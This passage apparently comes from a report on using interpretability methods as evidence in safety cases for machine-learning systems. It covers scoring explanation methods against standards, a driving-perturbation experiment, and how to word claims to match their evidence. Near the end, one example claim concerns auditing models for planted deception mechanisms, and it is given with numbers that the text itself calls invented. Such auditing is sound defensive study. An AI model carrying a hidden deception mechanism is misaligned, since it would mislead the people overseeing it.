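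The 19 criteria come from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, a standard on faults in vehicle electronics. They cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. One criterion for the first stage requires a directed causal path from an input condition to a hazardous behaviour.

They then scored six methods by type of output. A method gets 2 points on a criterion if its output always contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it cannot. SHAP gets 0 for the causal path, because a ranked list of features has no arrows between them. A structural causal model gets 2, because it is a graph with arrows from causes to effects. These are the results across all 19 criteria:

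| Method | Type | Satisfied | Partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Causal | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Causal | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation (a changed input that changes the output) | Example-based | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Correlational | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons written by the driving model | Language-based | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | Correlational | 2 | 3 | 14 |

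The score for each stage is the best causal method's score minus the best non-causal method's score, divided by the maximum possible score. A stage is judged to need a causal method if the result is at least 30%. Hazard identification has four criteria and so a maximum of 8 points. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method scores 3, which gives (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%. Data management and incident investigation both come to 50%. At the other four stages, which include verification and runtime monitoring, causal methods have no advantage.

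Priyadershi and colleagues stress that a method can produce the right type of output with the wrong content. For example, a causal graph whose arrows are all wrong would still pass a test of whether it has arrows. Their driving experiment shows that this is a practical problem.

### The driving experiment

One study altered 1,996 clips of real driving in seven ways, such as adding fog, rain or motion blur. With one clean version and 39 altered versions of each clip, this made 79,840 cases. The study then fitted a causal model to find which alterations changed the path the driving model planned.

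The causal model detected only three of the seven alterations (brightness, darkness and random noise). With a looser statistical threshold it also detected fog, but it never detected motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. A direct comparison of clean and altered clips found effects for all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of their statistical test on this dataset. They also tried to identify the alteration from the signals it produced further along in the system. They were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common alteration.

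The direct comparison measures the effect of an intervention, because the researchers altered the clips themselves and compared the planned paths with and without the alterations. Their term for it, "correlational screen", therefore understates it. The comparison does not reveal the steps between an alteration and the changed path, which the causal graph is meant to supply. But the best causal evidence in the experiment about which alterations matter came from running the driving model on altered clips, without any explanation method.

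### What the standards mean by "causal"

The result for hazard identification depends on how one reads the standards. Where the standards call for causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take this to mean evidence about interventions and counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

The documents give some support to a looser reading. ISO/PAS 8800 contains a "causal model", which ISO describes as a conceptual model for reasoning about errors and their causes. In the clause that Priyadershi and colleagues quote, a triggering condition activates a fault or insufficiency, which results in an error. AMLAS similarly has a "simplified linear chain of events" from a failure of the learned component to a hazard. An engineer who knows the system could write out such a chain and test each step without fitting a causal model. *Assessing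 Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the requirements AMLAS places on the component itself always concern performance and robustness.

ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes hazard analysis from its scope and leaves it to other standards, yet three of the four criteria for hazard identification cite ISO/PAS 8800. Two of those three, on effect size and on ruling out confounding causes, formalise what Priyadershi and colleagues think the clauses imply. Without these two, the gap at that stage could fall to 25%, below their threshold, depending on which criteria gave the best non-causal method its points.

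Other parts of ISO/PAS 8800 support Priyadershi and colleagues' reading, since by their account it lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But the contents page of ISO's August 2024 draft also lists saliency maps and interpretable features. A formal causal model therefore looks like one way to meet the standards, and Priyadershi and colleagues have not shown that it is the only way. They scored each method alone, whereas a safety case can use SHAP to list suspected causes and then test each one by experiment.

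### Supporting evidence or false confidence

Priyadershi and colleagues still see a use for methods that fail their criteria. In a set of failures that the driving model's written reasons did not reveal, SHAP ranked the alteration that caused the failure among its top five features 52.9% of the time. Engineers could use such a list to decide what to investigate first, as long as they do not present it as the main causal evidence.

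According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues take a more pragmatic view of interpretability and would judge methods by their success on measurable tasks chosen to stand in for the ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task matters only if it carries over to that goal, so researchers still have to rule out explanations that would pass the task but fail later.

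Critics worry that explanations make people more confident than they should be. In one case from the driving experiment, while the car was slowly approaching a stop signal, a change in brightness shifted its planned path by 32 metres. The driving model's written reasons stayed the same, SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's diagnosis pointed to a symptom rather than the cause. This case comes from a set chosen because the reasons had not changed. But across all 19,461 altered cases with large shifts, the written action, target or reason changed in only 48.4%, so a reviewer who watched only for such changes would have missed more than half of these shifts.

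A whole safety case can mislead in a similar way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn of "pathological coherence", in which an argument is consistent only because its writers left out awkward facts. They think the danger is growing because developers work under time pressure and AI tools can write polished safety documents that nobody fully understands.

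In August 2026, they proposed documenting understanding as well as evidence. One document explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It also lists the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", deliberate simplifications that make the system easier to understand, and explains why each is "true enough" for that decision. A surrogate is a natural example, since a worst-case error bound shows whether it is accurate enough for a given safety limit. A saliency map has no error bound, so a team would find the same judgement much harder to justify.

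In a second document, the person making the decision states which parts of the case they can explain themselves and which they take on trust, and why. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how a verifier works if its results are reliable. But if the proof used generated images, the decision depends on whether those images resemble the real camera's. A manager who doesn't know this must find out, find good grounds to trust someone else's judgement, or not decide.

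Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that they could apply it and that it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests of understanding, such as defending the case without AI assistance, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the method reduces false confidence. A statement of understanding could be well written but lack substance, just as the safety case it accompanies could.

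### Wording a claim to match its evidence

The table gives wordings for claims about a network, roughly from weakest to strongest. Each needs a link between the evidence and the network, a scope and suitable evidence:

| Claim | Link | Scope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our tool showed no sign of X." | None, since the claim is about the tool's output | The inputs and components inspected | A record of the inspection |
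| "This layer contains enough information to predict concept C." | The labels match what people mean by C | Inputs like the labelled ones | Accuracy on new examples, with a check for memorisation |
| "The network will probably behave like the proxy." | Measured agreement | Inputs like the tested ones | Fidelity on new inputs, including those that matter most for safety |
| "Changing component A changes behaviour B." | None, if the team alters the network itself | The tested inputs and type of change | Interventions, compared with random changes of similar size |
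| "The network breaks rule P on at most 5% of inputs, with 95% confidence." | Statistical bound | A stated distribution of inputs | Independent samples from that distribution |
| "The network meets P with its limit loosened by e." | Worst-case error bound | Every input in a stated set | A proof about the proxy and a proof of the bound |
| "The network meets P." | Exact equivalence or sound over-approximation | Every input in a stated set | A proof about the proxy and a proof of the link |
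| "The network is safe enough for this use." | Every link in the argument, and the premise that the rules capture safety | All the conditions of use | A complete safety case |

The order is only approximate because some of these claims concern the network's outputs and others its internals.

Overstated claims usually drop the scope or the link. After the study of rules such as "wheels > ears", someone might write: "The classifier recognises trucks for the right reasons." The evidence supports something closer to this:

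> When translated into CLIP's space, the classifier's activations were closer to the direction for "rectangular" than to the one for "patterned" on more than 95% of the relevant training images. A solver found activations within the observed limits that the classifier labels "truck" but that break this rule. We do not know whether any image produces these activations.

The original claim is about what causes the label, so it would need an intervention, such as covering the wheels in photographs of trucks.

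A team that verified small controllers in place of an image controller might write: "The controller brings the pendulum to its goal from every start in this region." With a margin based on 60 trial runs, it could say:

> In simulation, if we draw a start at random from this region the same way we did for the trial runs, the image controller has at least a 95% chance of staying within the verified tube, which ends inside the goal.

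The 95% accounts for chance in both the trial runs and the new start. The team would need a worst-case bound on the difference between the two controllers to keep the word "every", and evidence about the real camera and pendulum to drop "in simulation".

The last example is a clean inspection: "The model has no mechanism for deception." With invented numbers, a better version would be:

> Two auditors examined the components with the top 10% of attribution scores on 5,000 prompts from ordinary use and found none that they recognised as part of a deception mechanism. In trials, the same procedure flagged 30 of 50 models with planted deception and 5 of 100 models without it.

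The second sentence gives the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which a reader needs to judge how much weight to give the clean result.

A narrow claim can still support deployment if the rest of the system ensures that the network is used only where the claim applies. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is assured only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The safety case must also show that the light sensor is reliable and that the driver can take over in time.
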